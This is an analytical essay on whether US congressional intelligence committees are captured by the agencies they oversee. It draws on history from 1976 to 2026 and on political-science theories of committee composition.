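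In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It suggested replacing it with either a joint committee modelled on the one for atomic energy or a single committee in each chamber that would control both policy and money. The commission did not explain in detail why it admired the atomic energy committee, but it was probably attracted by a small group with enough authority to make agencies listen.

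The Congressional Research Service doubted that Congress could recreate the Joint Committee. Most legislators had known little about atomic energy and were happy to leave it to others, but nearly all cared about terrorism. The old committee had never operated while different parties controlled the House and Senate. It had also presented both chambers with a single bill, which gave them fewer alternatives. Many important questions never reached public debate because the committee's members had already settled them with officials.

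The Senate left the joint committee out of the reforms it adopted that October. The intelligence committees already had the same right to be kept "fully and currently informed", but the Congressional Research Service wondered whether they were using it properly or whether the words had lost their earlier force.

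## The congressional intelligence committees since 1976

The Senate and House intelligence committees have overseen secret agencies for five decades, mostly in closed session, but their behavior has varied widely. At different times they have cut off money for a secret war, accepted false denials from White House staff, defended the mass collection of telephone records, and fought the CIA over a study of how it treated prisoners. This variation suggests that secrecy alone is not enough to turn overseers into champions of the agencies they oversee.

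The political scientist Loch Johnson (2003), in *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, divides intelligence oversight since 1947 into eras of trust, uneasy partnership, distrust, partisan advocacy and congressional acquiescence. The agencies' work was secret in all five, so something else must explain the changes. Secrecy could still have made every committee somewhat more favorable to the agencies, but this history alone cannot show how much.

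### Deference and the investigations of 1975

For the CIA's first 27 years, small subcommittees in each chamber heard about its work in broad outline. In 1973 the agency's director, James Schlesinger, tried to tell Senator John Stennis, one of its main overseers, about its operations abroad. "No, no, my boy, don't tell me," Stennis replied, and urged him to go ahead with them. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone had deceived Stennis or rewarded him for looking away. Like many of his colleagues, he seems to have thought that a country fighting a cold war should leave its spies alone, so the CIA avoided his scrutiny without having to capture him.

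After the New York Times reported on domestic spying in December 1974, Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike led separate investigations. Investigators uncovered activities that the old subcommittees had not exposed, including plots to kill foreign leaders, illegal mail opening, and intelligence files on more than a million Americans. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had also run smear campaigns against civil rights leaders, opponents of the Vietnam War, and white supremacists.

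Many legislators were reluctant to confront the intelligence agencies. In January 1976 the House voted 246 to 124 to withhold the Pike committee's report unless the president cleared it. The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee that year and the House followed in 1977, over strong opposition from the agencies and the Armed Services committees. Reformers then proposed a 276-page charter for the agencies, but Congress passed a three-page law instead in 1980.

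### Nicaragua and the Iran-Contra affair

In the early 1980s the CIA secretly armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's Marxist government. Edward Boland, the House committee's first chairman, sponsored a series of laws to restrain the agency. The first, in 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. A stricter one in 1984 stopped any agency involved in intelligence from giving the Contras military support. That year the Senate committee's chairman, Barry Goldwater, learned that the CIA had helped mine Nicaragua's harbours. Goldwater was a conservative Republican and a critic of oversight, but he was furious that the CIA director, William Casey, had not properly informed him.

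Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, kept the Contras supplied through a private organization. They paid for it with donations and profits from secretly selling American missiles to Iran. In August 1986 Oliver North, the Marine officer who ran the operation, denied rumours about it to members of the House committee. Lee Hamilton, who had succeeded Boland as chairman, accepted the denial. The operation became public that autumn, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales.

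Officials who have to hide an operation from a committee evidently don't believe they have captured the committee. The House committee's majority had openly opposed the program and had won the vote to stop it. The committee failed because it depended on the same officials for the facts. Johnson concludes that overseers should put suspects under oath. Partisanship explains much of the rest, since members of both committees split sharply along party lines over Nicaragua, whereas almost all the committees' earlier decisions had been bipartisan.

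### Oversight that waits for a shock

Johnson worked for Church's committee and later developed what he calls a shock theory of oversight. Slick describes the cycle in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes* (2018), a review of Johnson's book *Spy Watching*. A scandal or intelligence failure attracts sustained news coverage. Congress investigates, perhaps passes a law, and watches the agencies closely for a while. Then members turn to other matters, and their monitoring lapses until the next scandal.

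Across ten intelligence shocks since 1947, oversight was usually more energetic when press coverage was heavier. That fits the theory, but worse scandals probably attract both more reporters and more investigators, so the coverage may not have caused all of the oversight. In 2003 Johnson counted about three years of intense, reactive investigation since 1975 and twenty-eight years in which routine "police patrol" was the norm. By 2018, according to Slick, he had concluded that the committees worked most reliably as firefighters and only rarely as police. The two views are compatible if the patrols were frequent but half-hearted.

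Johnson sorts overseers into four types. Ostriches leave the agencies alone, as Goldwater did at first. Cheerleaders, such as Newt Gingrich, the Republican who became Speaker of the House in 1995, promote them. "Lemon-suckers," such as Senator Daniel Moynihan, constantly find fault. Guardians, such as Hamilton, act as the agencies' partners but persistently examine their budgets and operations. Johnson (2008) thinks guardians fit democratic theory best. An ostrich may be as useful to a program as a cheerleader who champions it.

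His evidence comes from interviews, committee records, the questions members asked at public hearings, and his own experience as a staff member. He assigned the labels himself, and members can move between them.

If long exposure to secret programs captures people, members should become friendlier to the agencies over time. Most of the changes that Johnson describes went the other way:

- Boland began as a cheerleader, became a guardian, and ended as a lemon-sucker.
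- Goldwater became more critical after Casey misled him.
- Senator Richard Shelby took up oversight "with a vengeance" after the CIA director failed to invite him to a ceremony at the agency's headquarters.
- Senator Bob Graham became more adversarial after a difficult inquiry in 2002 into the September 11 attacks.
- Porter Goss, a former CIA officer who chaired the House committee, went from critic to advocate, but he did so as a Republican president replaced a Democratic one.

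These cases suggest that officials who mislead or snub a friendly overseer can quickly lose that overseer's support. But five people are too few to settle the matter, and a public quarrel is easier to notice than a member who gradually stops asking questions.

### Work that voters do not reward

The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that legislators neglect intelligence oversight because it does little to get them re-elected. Nearly all of the more than eighty officials, legislators and staff she interviewed thought oversight was bad and getting worse.

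Zegart also counted the hearings of fifteen committees in five years between 1985 and 2005. The intelligence committees ranked at the bottom in all but one of those years. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, including closed ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. The Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 241 for the Commerce Committee. These measures are crude, and Zegart accepts that nobody can count the telephone calls between committee staff and agencies, or the schemes that officials drop because they fear a hearing.

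Few organized groups reward members of Congress for overseeing intelligence. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, only 1,101, or 4 percent, dealt with foreign policy of any kind, and intelligence attracts even less interest. A senator from Iowa has good reason to master farm policy, but no state has a comparable concentration of voters who care about intelligence. As the former CIA director Michael Hayden told Zegart, "No member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by joining the committee. Contractors can lobby openly for a fighter plane but not for a secret satellite. If Zegart is right, committee members get little outside reward for speaking up, though they also face less lobbying to stay quiet.

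Members therefore have little reason to become experts. Only 2 of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Graham estimated that learning the basics took half of a senator's eight years on the committee. Between 1975 and 2008, 30 percent of Senate Armed Services Committee members served at least ten years on the committee, compared with 15 percent of Senate intelligence committee members. In the House, the figures were 32 and 5 percent.

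Term limits caused much of this gap. The House limits most members of its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate had its own limit until 2005. Zegart thinks the limits persisted because they let members move on to committees that do more for their constituents. She doubts the common explanation that Congress wanted to stop the agencies from co-opting members, because the armed services committees face a similar danger and have no such limits.

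The committees' power over money is also weak. They authorize intelligence programs, but the appropriations committees provide the funds. For the 2010 budget, the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee handled $636 billion with seven professional staff. One senator said it usually took "about twenty minutes" to go through the intelligence bill. Agencies that dislike an intelligence committee's decision can quietly appeal to the appropriators.

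A rare public example came in 2004, when Senator Jay Rockefeller complained on the Senate floor about a classified program that he called wasteful and dangerous. The New York Times reported that the program was a satellite that could take photographs only by day and in clear weather, and that its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion. The intelligence committee had voted twice to cancel it, with support from both parties. The appropriators kept funding it anyway, which suggests that a program with several overseers may need the support of only one.

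Zegart's theory explains years of inattention better than bursts of effort. She predicted that oversight was unlikely to improve under President Obama because the incentives had not changed, but the Senate committee was already two years into its largest investigation since the Church Committee's.

### Telling neglect from capture

A neglectful committee looks much like a captured one from outside, because both hold few hearings, approve budgets and expose little. But the two should behave differently when reporters reveal what a program has been doing.

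| Explanation | Before the scandal | After the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Members know little and ask little | Members investigate, because voters are now watching |
| Economic capture | Members may know, but silence pays better | Members turn on the program once exposing it pays better |
| Cultural or cognitive capture | Members know and approve | Members defend the program, even as evidence against it grows |
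| Honest agreement | Members know and approve | Members defend the program until the evidence changes |
| Party loyalty | Support depends on whose program it is | Members divide by party |

Even then, neglect is hard to distinguish from economic capture. A front-page scandal raises r, the overseer's reward for reporting in the condition r ≥ t·G, so a member who kept quiet for the sake of a career may join the critics as quickly as one who had been inattentive. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to find out what each member knew before the scandal.

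### The telephone records

After the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. From 2006 the agency relied on secret court orders under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Officials and the court interpreted Section 215 to cover practically everyone's call records.

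The intelligence committees knew about the phone records program. Two Democrats on the Senate committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, objected as strongly as the secrecy rules allowed. In May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government interpreted the law, but he could not disclose the interpretation. He and Udall also spent much of that year asking for evidence that a similar program for email records was useful. Officials could not provide it, and the NSA ended the program that year. The two senators later said that the agencies had significantly exaggerated its effectiveness to Congress and the court.

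At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden had sent him the question the day before. Other committee members had access to the same secret briefings, but none publicly corrected Clapper.

On June 5 the Guardian published one of the court orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The next day the Senate committee's Democratic chair, Dianne Feinstein, and its senior Republican, Saxby Chambliss, defended the program. "It's called protecting America," Feinstein said. In October the committee voted 11 to 4 for Feinstein's bill, which would have kept the program but added some limits.

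In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which telephone records from the NSA's bulk collection program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorized the program. The next month Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. Slick calls the legislative response to Snowden modest. It fits the shock theory poorly, because months of front-page coverage led to relatively little change.

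Either capture or honest agreement explains the leaders' behaviour. They had known about the program for years, which rules out neglect. Party doesn't explain it because a Republican president had started the program, a Democrat had continued it, and leaders of both parties defended it. The agencies' exaggerations are the kind of effort that capture requires, but nobody has shown that accurate figures would have changed the leaders' minds. Feinstein also voted for the 2015 law, which suggests that her support had limits.

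Wyden and Feinstein, both Democrats, joined the committee in 2001 and came to opposite conclusions after twelve years of the same access, so long exposure to secrets does not convert everyone. Wyden could still object from inside the committee in 2013 because the Senate had abolished the term limit that many people regarded as protection against capture.

### The study of CIA interrogation

Feinstein was much harder on the CIA. After the September 11 attacks, the agency held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and used methods such as waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. Until September 2006, it told the Senate committee's leaders about these methods but not the other members. In December 2007, the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Committee staff began reading the agency's cables to find out what the tapes had shown,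 and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

Republicans withdrew that autumn after the Justice Department widened a criminal investigation, arguing that CIA officers would no longer agree to interviews. The Democratic staff continued with documents alone and went through more than six million pages at a building the CIA provided. In December 2012 the committee approved the study of more than 6,700 pages by 9 votes to 6, with one Republican, Olympia Snowe, joining the Democrats. The study concluded that the harsh methods had not been an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress and the White House inaccurate information. The CIA admitted mistakes but insisted that the program had produced valuable intelligence. Republicans on the committee criticized the staff for not interviewing anyone.

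The staff had also obtained an internal CIA review that seemed to support some of their findings. The CIA suspected that the staff had no right to the review, and CIA employees searched a computer drive that the agency had set aside for the committee. The agency's acting general counsel then asked the Justice Department to consider whether the staff had committed a crime. In March 2014 Feinstein said on the Senate floor that the CIA might have violated the Constitution. The CIA director, John Brennan, at first denied that the agency had hacked into the committee's computers. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the drive, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department did not prosecute anyone on either side.

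In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to release the study's summary, with some Republicans who rejected the findings voting in favor. It published the summary that December. A month later the new Republican chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies of the full study.

A captured committee would hardly have spent more than five years on this investigation. Neglect fits the years before 2007, and a news report started the investigation, as Johnson's theory would predict. But the long effort that followed owed more to a determined chair than to voters. Party explains much of the voting, because the methods belonged to a Republican president's program. It does not fully explain Feinstein's conduct, since she was fighting a CIA director whom a Democratic president had appointed. In the same years, she defended the NSA's collection of telephone records and attacked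 the CIA's interrogations, so classifying her simply as captured or independent makes little sense.

### The committees in 2025 and 2026

Party loyalty has been easier to see in President Trump's second term. In January 2025 the Republican Speaker removed Mike Turner, another Republican, as chairman of the House committee. Turner said the Speaker had cited concerns from Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. The Speaker denied this. That February, the Senate committee approved Tulsi Gabbard's nomination as director of national intelligence 9 to 8, along party lines. *Clayton inches closer to intelligence chief confirmation vote* (Sivak and Grinstein, 2026) reports that the committee approved Jay Clayton, Trump's choice to replace her, by the same margin in July 2026.

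The Trump administration fired or forced out hundreds of intelligence officers, including at least two analysts who had worked on an assessment that contradicted White House policy on Venezuela. According to The Straits Times' *House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies* (2026), the Republican-run Congress did little to scrutinize the state of the agencies. If the agencies had captured the committees' Republican majorities, those members should have defended them, but they stayed silent, which helped the president.

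Officials also showed that they could withhold intelligence from the committees. Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers after the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) also reports that Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

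The dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is closer to the pattern of 2013. This law lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and in doing so it also collects messages to and from Americans. In early June 2026, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, hoped to renew it for three years with support from the senior Democrat, Mark Warner. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no intelligence experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) reports that Democrats refused to support the renewal, seven Republicans also voted no, and the measure failed 47 to 52. Warner offered to support a short extension if Trump appointed Gabbard's experienced deputy instead. Wyden, who wanted new privacy protections,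 blocked one attempt at an extension. The law expired that month, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until March 2027.

In November the Democrats won both chambers. Warner and Jim Himes, who will chair the House committee from January 2027, still wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met. Himes warned that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702", according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026), a critical article that calls him the intelligence community's strongest ally in Congress. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Wyden as saying that reform had never felt so close.

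Party loyalty cannot explain why two leading Democrats want to preserve a surveillance power for a president they oppose. They may be captured, or they may think the power is worth having under any president. Knowledgeable people disagree about what the public interest requires. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, by someone who helped write the 2004 intelligence reform law, calls Congress "AWOL" partly because it let Section 702 expire.

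Himes also plans to investigate the firings, the administration's relationships with contractors, and covert operations abroad. The contractors and covert operations will be a better test of his independence, because even a champion of the agencies would happily investigate the firings to protect the agencies from the president.

### How much capture explains

Neglect probably explains more of the committees' quiet years than capture does. Congress investigated aggressively after the scandals of 1974 and 1986, when members suddenly had something to gain. Much of what Zegart found would also be true of a dull subject that nobody had tried to control. Economic capture could produce the same shift from silence to investigation, but there is little evidence that many members had known about the abuses and kept quiet in return for rewards. Party loyalty explains the split over Nicaragua and most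 of the recent votes on nominees better than either neglect or capture does.

Capture remains a serious possibility when well-informed leaders of both parties defend a program together, as they did with the telephone records. The evidence in that case does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. One can reasonably argue that the program harmed the public interest, and some evidence suggests that officials exaggerated. The evidence that the leaders changed their views is much weaker. They may have trusted the agencies before joining the committees, since people who do may be more likely to seek seats and party leaders may prefer to appoint them.

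Transcripts of the committees' closed briefings from 2006 to 2013 on the telephone records program could help settle the question. If members asked whether the program worked and officials gave inflated answers, the case for capture would be much stronger. If hardly anyone asked, Zegart's explanation would look more likely.

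## Whether secrecy itself makes overseers into champions

Legislators also promote farming, weapons and rockets from committees that do much of their work in public. Testing whether secrecy turns overseers into champions requires comparing cleared committees with these open ones. Political scientists have studied open committees for decades, partly to find out whether members become enthusiastic about a program after joining a committee or ask for the seat because they already are.

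### Why members want particular seats

The distributive theory of committees, which Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast helped to develop from the late 1970s, starts with legislators who represent different places and want to be re-elected. A member from a farming district cares a lot about crop prices and little about public housing, and a member from a big city has the opposite priorities. Each could gain by voting for the other's program. But the two votes may be years apart, and whoever benefits first can break the deal.

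*The Industrial Organization of Congress* (Weingast and Marshall 1988) argues that committees protect vote trades from being broken later. Suppose members who want dams trade votes with members who want an agency that helps an industry in their districts. Once the dams are built, the members who wanted them could join a new majority to abolish the agency. But if the agency's supporters control the committee that handles it, they can refuse to send the bill to the floor. If this is right, members will seek seats on the committees that matter most to their districts, and committees will fill with "high demanders", people who want more of whatever they oversee.

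Committee assignments for new House members in the 1960s and early 1970s fit this account. Three-quarters of the new members asked for three committees or fewer, and 59 percent got their first choice. When a committee had fewer requests than vacancies, 94 percent of those who listed it first got it. Members from districts with many farm workers or military employees were more likely to ask for the matching committees.

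Secrecy could make a committee of high demanders more powerful. Shepsle and Weingast point out in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that a committee's rights to block and propose bills don't fully explain its power, because other members can amend its proposals or use a discharge petition to force a bill out of it. But few members will try to cut a program they don't know exists. Secrecy can therefore give existing champions more influence without creating new ones.

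The theory fits the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fairly well, since many of its members came from states with laboratories and uranium mines. It fits the intelligence committees less well because, as Zegart found, intelligence brings few benefits to most districts. Some members still want those seats. According to *The Partisanship of House Committees and Member Self-Selection*, the Congressional Progressive Caucus threatened after the 2018 elections to oppose Nancy Pelosi as Speaker unless she guaranteed its members seats on several sought-after committees, including Intelligence.

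### Committees the chamber can believe

Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel objected that a legislature would be foolish to let enthusiasts take over its committees. Mickler (2017), in *Parliamentary committees in a party-centred context*, explains their alternative, the informational theory. Legislators don't know what a policy will do, so they rely on a committee to find out. They have little reason to believe a committee whose goals differ from theirs, so they should appoint members who resemble the whole chamber.

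A simple version of the model shows how trust breaks down. Suppose the best budget for a program, in the chamber's view, could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Only the committee knows the value, and everyone knows that the committee always wants to spend c more than the chamber does. If the chamber believed exact figures, the committee would inflate them. The committee can credibly reveal only which of N ranges contains the value, and N has to satisfy

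2N(N − 1)c < 100

If c is 5, the committee can distinguish up to three ranges. If c is 10, it can distinguish only two, with the boundary at 30, and the chamber sets a budget of 15 when it hears "low" and 65 when it hears "high". If c is 25 or more, the chamber learns nothing and sets a budget of 50 whatever the committee says. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2019) tested the theory in a laboratory and found that biased committee members still passed on useful information, but that more extreme biases reduced it.

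On this theory, Congress should take the most care to appoint representative members to committees that oversee the subjects it knows least about, such as secret programs. But the model assumes that the chamber knows how biased its committee is, and legislators who have never seen a cleared committee at work may have only a vague idea of that bias.

### How unusual are committee members?

Weingast and Marshall compared the House committees of 1978 using interest groups' ratings of members' votes. On the American Security Council's National Security Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives high scores to supporters of a strong defense, the 38 members of the Armed Services Committee averaged 76.8, compared with 59.1 for the rest of the House.

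Groseclose (1994), in *The Committee Outlier Debate*, attributed the apparent strength of Weingast and Marshall's results largely to statistical mistakes. Their t-statistic for Armed Services was 17.87, which would require the members' scores to have a standard deviation of only about 6 points. With a more realistic 35 points, the t-statistic would be about 3. This is much weaker evidence, but a gap of this size would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

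Krehbiel (1990), in *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, used similar ratings for the four Congresses from 1979 to 1987. With few exceptions, he could not confidently reject the hypothesis that a committee had the same preferences as its chamber. This does not prove that the preferences were the same, because a committee of about 40 people has to differ a good deal from its chamber for a statistical test to detect the difference.

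Groseclose tested ten House committees with a different method. For each one, he had a computer draw 20,000 committees at random from the 1985 House membership and counted how many were at least as extreme as the real one. Espino and Franz (2003), in *Re-Testing Committee Composition Hypotheses for the U.S. Congress*, repeated the test and got nearly the same results. Almost none of the random committees was as hawkish as the real Armed Services Committee (p = 0.000 to three decimal places). For Agriculture, using the National Farmers Union's ratings, 29 percent of random committees were at least as extreme as the real one. Only 2 of the 21 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one.

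Armed Services was unusually hawkish mainly because of its Democrats. They were at least as hawkish as practically every random group of Democrats, while about 70 percent of random groups of Republicans were at least as hawkish as the committee's Republicans. When hawks from both parties seek seats on a committee, its leaders may defend a program together without having been captured. The bipartisan defense of the telephone records program in 2013 could have a similar explanation.

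These tests may miss the enthusiasm that matters most. Hall and Grofman (1990), in *The Committee Assignment Process and the Conditional Nature of Committee Bias*, argue that floor votes are the wrong data and that committees should be biased only under some conditions. A member can fight for cotton subsidies in committee and vote like any other party member on the floor, so the result for Agriculture is weak evidence that its members were typical. *The Effects of Measurement and Methods Decisions on Committee Preference Outlier Results* (2008) notes that studies with different measures and methods have reached conflicting results. *Outlying committees in the statehouse* points out that most of the evidence comes from one chamber, the US House.

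### Champions in full view

Studies of what committees do give stronger evidence that open committees have champions. *Congressional Committees* (Evans 2011) describes Charles Jones's research on the House Agriculture Committee in the early 1960s. The committee's members came disproportionately from districts that depended on farming, and it had separate subcommittees for cotton, dairy products, livestock and feed grains. Democrats tended to represent cotton, rice and tobacco growers, and Republicans wheat and corn growers. The parties often fought, largely because their farmers grew different crops.

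In 2022 both Armed Services committees voted for more military spending than President Biden had requested. The House committee, which debated its bill in public, added $37 billion, while the Senate committee added $45 billion after writing most of its bill in closed session. The difference was about 1 percent of the president's request, so the closed sessions cannot have mattered much. Wooten and Claypool (2022), in *After Industry Gives $10 Million to Congressional Defense Committee Members*, connect the increase with the industry's donations. But contractors like to give to legislators who already agree with them, and members had other reasons to spend more that year, including high inflation and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

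Open hearings do not guarantee independent information either. In *Called to Testify*, Blankshain, Milonopoulos and Reveron (2025) found that the House Armed Services Committee relied heavily on government civilians and senior officers across some 6,500 witness appearances between 1975 and 2016. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) studied nearly 22,000 congressional committee hearings held between 1971 and 2010 and found that the quality of information declined rapidly in some fields and much less in others. Cleared committees probably depend more on officials, but open committees also hear a good deal from the people they oversee.

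Senator Richard Shelby oversaw both secret and open programs. On the intelligence committee he became one of the CIA's harshest critics. As a senior member of the Appropriations Committee, he championed the Space Launch System, a rocket that Congress ordered in 2010 and NASA manages from his home state of Alabama. In 2022 NASA's inspector general estimated that each of the first four flights would cost $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems. Shelby is only one senator, but jobs in Alabama explain his behaviour better than secrecy does.

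In the Niskanen Center interview *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?*, a researcher argues that legislators who champion grant programs out of self-interest can make them more effective. Members can partly choose their committees, and formulas based on population or need limit how far they can favour their own states. Outsiders can't check how a secret program divides its contracts the way they can check a public formula.

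A closed committee can also be hard on the programs it oversees. In the 1950s and early 1960s the House Appropriations Committee held nearly all its hearings behind closed doors, although it later published edited transcripts. Richard Fenno, whose research Evans describes, found that members shared a norm of keeping budgets low. The committee's leaders supported this norm by putting members only on subcommittees whose subjects did not affect their districts.

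By the mid-1960s the leaders had dropped that rule, and members with a stake in the programs gained seats. Weingast and Marshall cite John Ferejohn's finding that the Public Works subcommittee's spending then rose significantly. The hearings were still closed, so secrecy does not explain the change. Congress was spending more on many things in those years, but the episode suggests that who gets the seats matters more than whether the hearings are open.

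### Four explanations for a champion

Several explanations are possible when a member of a cleared committee champions a program, and they make different predictions. Briefings, friendships or rewards might have influenced the member after they joined. The member might have favoured the program all along, or might be loyal to the president who runs it. The member might also have seen better information than outsiders have and drawn a sensible conclusion from it.

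| Explanation | Member joins | Presidency changes party | Secrets come out | Member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence after appointment | Support grows over months or years | Little change | Member still defends the program, but outsiders aren't persuaded | Support fades as contact ends |
| Selection before appointment | Support was already high | Little change | Little change | Little change |
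| Party loyalty | Support depends on who is president | Support reverses | Congress divides by party | Support still follows the presidency |
| Honest agreement | Support follows what the briefings reveal | Little change | Outsiders who see the same evidence come to agree | Support lasts until the evidence changes |

Influence and honest agreement are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because either can turn a sceptic into a supporter soon after the first briefings. The release of secrets is the best test, because outsiders can then judge much of the same evidence without having spent years with the officials.

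In July 2013, after Edward Snowden's leak, the House voted only 217 to 205 against ending the bulk collection of telephone records, which the committee leaders were defending. Aftergood (2013), in *Fractured Consensus*, called the vote an extraordinary loss of support for the national security establishment. The close vote is some evidence against the view that the leaders defended the program because they honestly agreed with it. But Aftergood also thought the debate reflected different values more than different facts, and people can read the same evidence and still disagree about privacy.

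Loyalty to the president does not explain the vote well either. Under Barack Obama, a Democrat, 111 Democrats and 94 Republicans voted to end the collection. In April 2024, under another Democratic president, the House considered requiring officials to get a warrant before searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages. The amendment failed in a 212–212 tie. *HOUSE DIVIDED* (Bluey, 2024) reports that 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats supported it. The two votes were on different programs, but the parties had roughly traded places while the president's party was the same. Republican anger at the Federal Bureau of Investigation over its inquiry into Donald Trump's 2016 campaign is a likelier reason for the shift.

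In the 2024 debate, according to the digital rights group EFF, members of the House Judiciary Committee wanted officials to get court approval for most of these searches, while members of the Intelligence Committee wanted to expand Section 702. Demand Progress, which also campaigned for the warrant rule, complained that House leaders kept Judiciary's bill off the floor and that the House adopted the Intelligence Committee's expansions.

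Both committees were judging the same program, so its merits cannot explain why they disagreed. Secrecy might explain it, because the Intelligence Committee does far more of its work in closed session. But Judiciary attracts members who care about civil liberties, and party leaders choose the members of Intelligence, so the disagreement could also come from who joins each committee.

### Following the same legislators

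The best way to separate selection from influence is to compare legislators' support for a program before and after they join a committee. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average legislator scores 50 on support and a committee's members score 70. If the members scored 62 before they joined, selection accounts for 12 points of the gap. If similar legislators who never joined rose from 62 to 65 over the same years, wider events account for another 3 points, and the committee's influence or honest persuasion accounts for at most the remaining 5.

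This method has already changed what researchers believe about committees and spending. Older studies compared different members. In 1970, for example, applications for water and sewage grants succeeded 31 percent of the time if the area's representative sat on the relevant appropriations subcommittee, and 18 percent if the representative sat on neither of the relevant committees. But members from places likely to win grants anyway may have sought those seats.

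*Redressing grievances*, in National Affairs, summarises a study in which Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler used decades of spending data to follow the same members of Congress as they gained and lost committee seats. Key seats brought little additional money. The exceptions were the chairs of appropriations subcommittees, who got more for their constituents, but only from programs their own subcommittees controlled.

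Tracking members' votes over time gives somewhat more support to the idea that committees influence members after appointment. Ryan (2022) compared each legislator's votes over time and used redistricting as a natural experiment. Legislators' votes matched their districts when they were first elected but did not adjust when their districts changed. Legislators from moderate districts voted differently from what their constituents wanted if they served on committees that tend to produce extreme partisan or information-based preferences. Legislators with less secure seats followed their districts more closely.

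Ryan's results suggest that serving on certain committees can pull members away from their voters. The cause could be pressure from party leaders or information that voters don't have, neither of which is capture. If electoral risk keeps members close to their voters, secrecy may weaken that restraint.

When a party loses many House seats in an election, some of its remaining members have to give up committee places they would have liked to keep. Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer found that businesses with an interest in the committee's work quickly reduced their donations to these members. Material rewards evidently depend on holding the committee seat, so a champion motivated by them should lose enthusiasm after leaving. The finding is about donors, however, and does not show whether the members' opinions changed.

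### A study of cleared committees

Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on the intelligence committees. Researchers could take everyone who has joined either committee since 1976 and collect their public votes and statements on intelligence, from several years before appointment to several years after departure. They could match each member with a colleague from the same party who had a similar record and asked for a seat but did not get one. Some of the requests probably survive in party leaders' papers.

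This would measure the effect of joining the committee but not the effect of secrecy. For that, researchers would need to repeat the study on more open committees, such as Armed Services and Judiciary, and calculate

(change in cleared members − change in their matches) − (change in open-committee members − change in their matches)

If the first difference were 5 points and the second 4, secrecy would account for at most 1 point. The House's four-term limit would help with the last column of the table, because it removes members from the Intelligence Committee whether or not they have lost interest in the agencies.

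An effect that small would be very hard to detect. Suppose researchers found 200 cleared members and 200 good matches, and that the changes in individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. Their estimate for cleared members would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The difference between that estimate and one from an equally large study of open committees would have a margin of about 5.5 points. The researchers could probably detect a sizeable effect of joining a cleared committee, but they might not be able to tell whether secrecy is the reason.

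The bigger obstacle is that Congress seldom votes in public on intelligence, and a member who votes for the agencies on the floor may have fought them in a closed session. Cleared researchers could read the committees' transcripts, rate each member's questions without knowing who asked them, and publish only the totals. They could start with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, since historians have already used some of its closed records. The committee oversaw both secret weapons and increasingly open civilian reactors, so researchers could compare how the same members behaved in the two fields.

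Party leaders create another problem if they appoint people they expect to become friendlier to the agencies, because it would then look as though serving on the committee had changed them. Matching these members with colleagues whose views were already moving in the same direction would help, but only if those earlier changes were public.

### Raising, hiding or lengthening support

The claim that secrecy produces champions could mean that it makes more overseers become champions, that it stops outsiders from noticing them, or that it keeps them champions for longer. Suppose that each year a fraction s of the other members become champions and a fraction e of the champions stop. In the long run, the share of members who are champions will be

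s / (s + e)

With s at 10 percent and e at 20 percent, a third of the members will be champions. If secrecy doubles s to 20 percent, the share rises to a half. If secrecy instead halves e to 10 percent, the share also rises to a half, although no member has become more likely to start championing the program. If half the members are champions but outsiders can recognise only two-thirds of them, the outsiders will count a third of the committee as champions and conclude that secrecy has had no effect.

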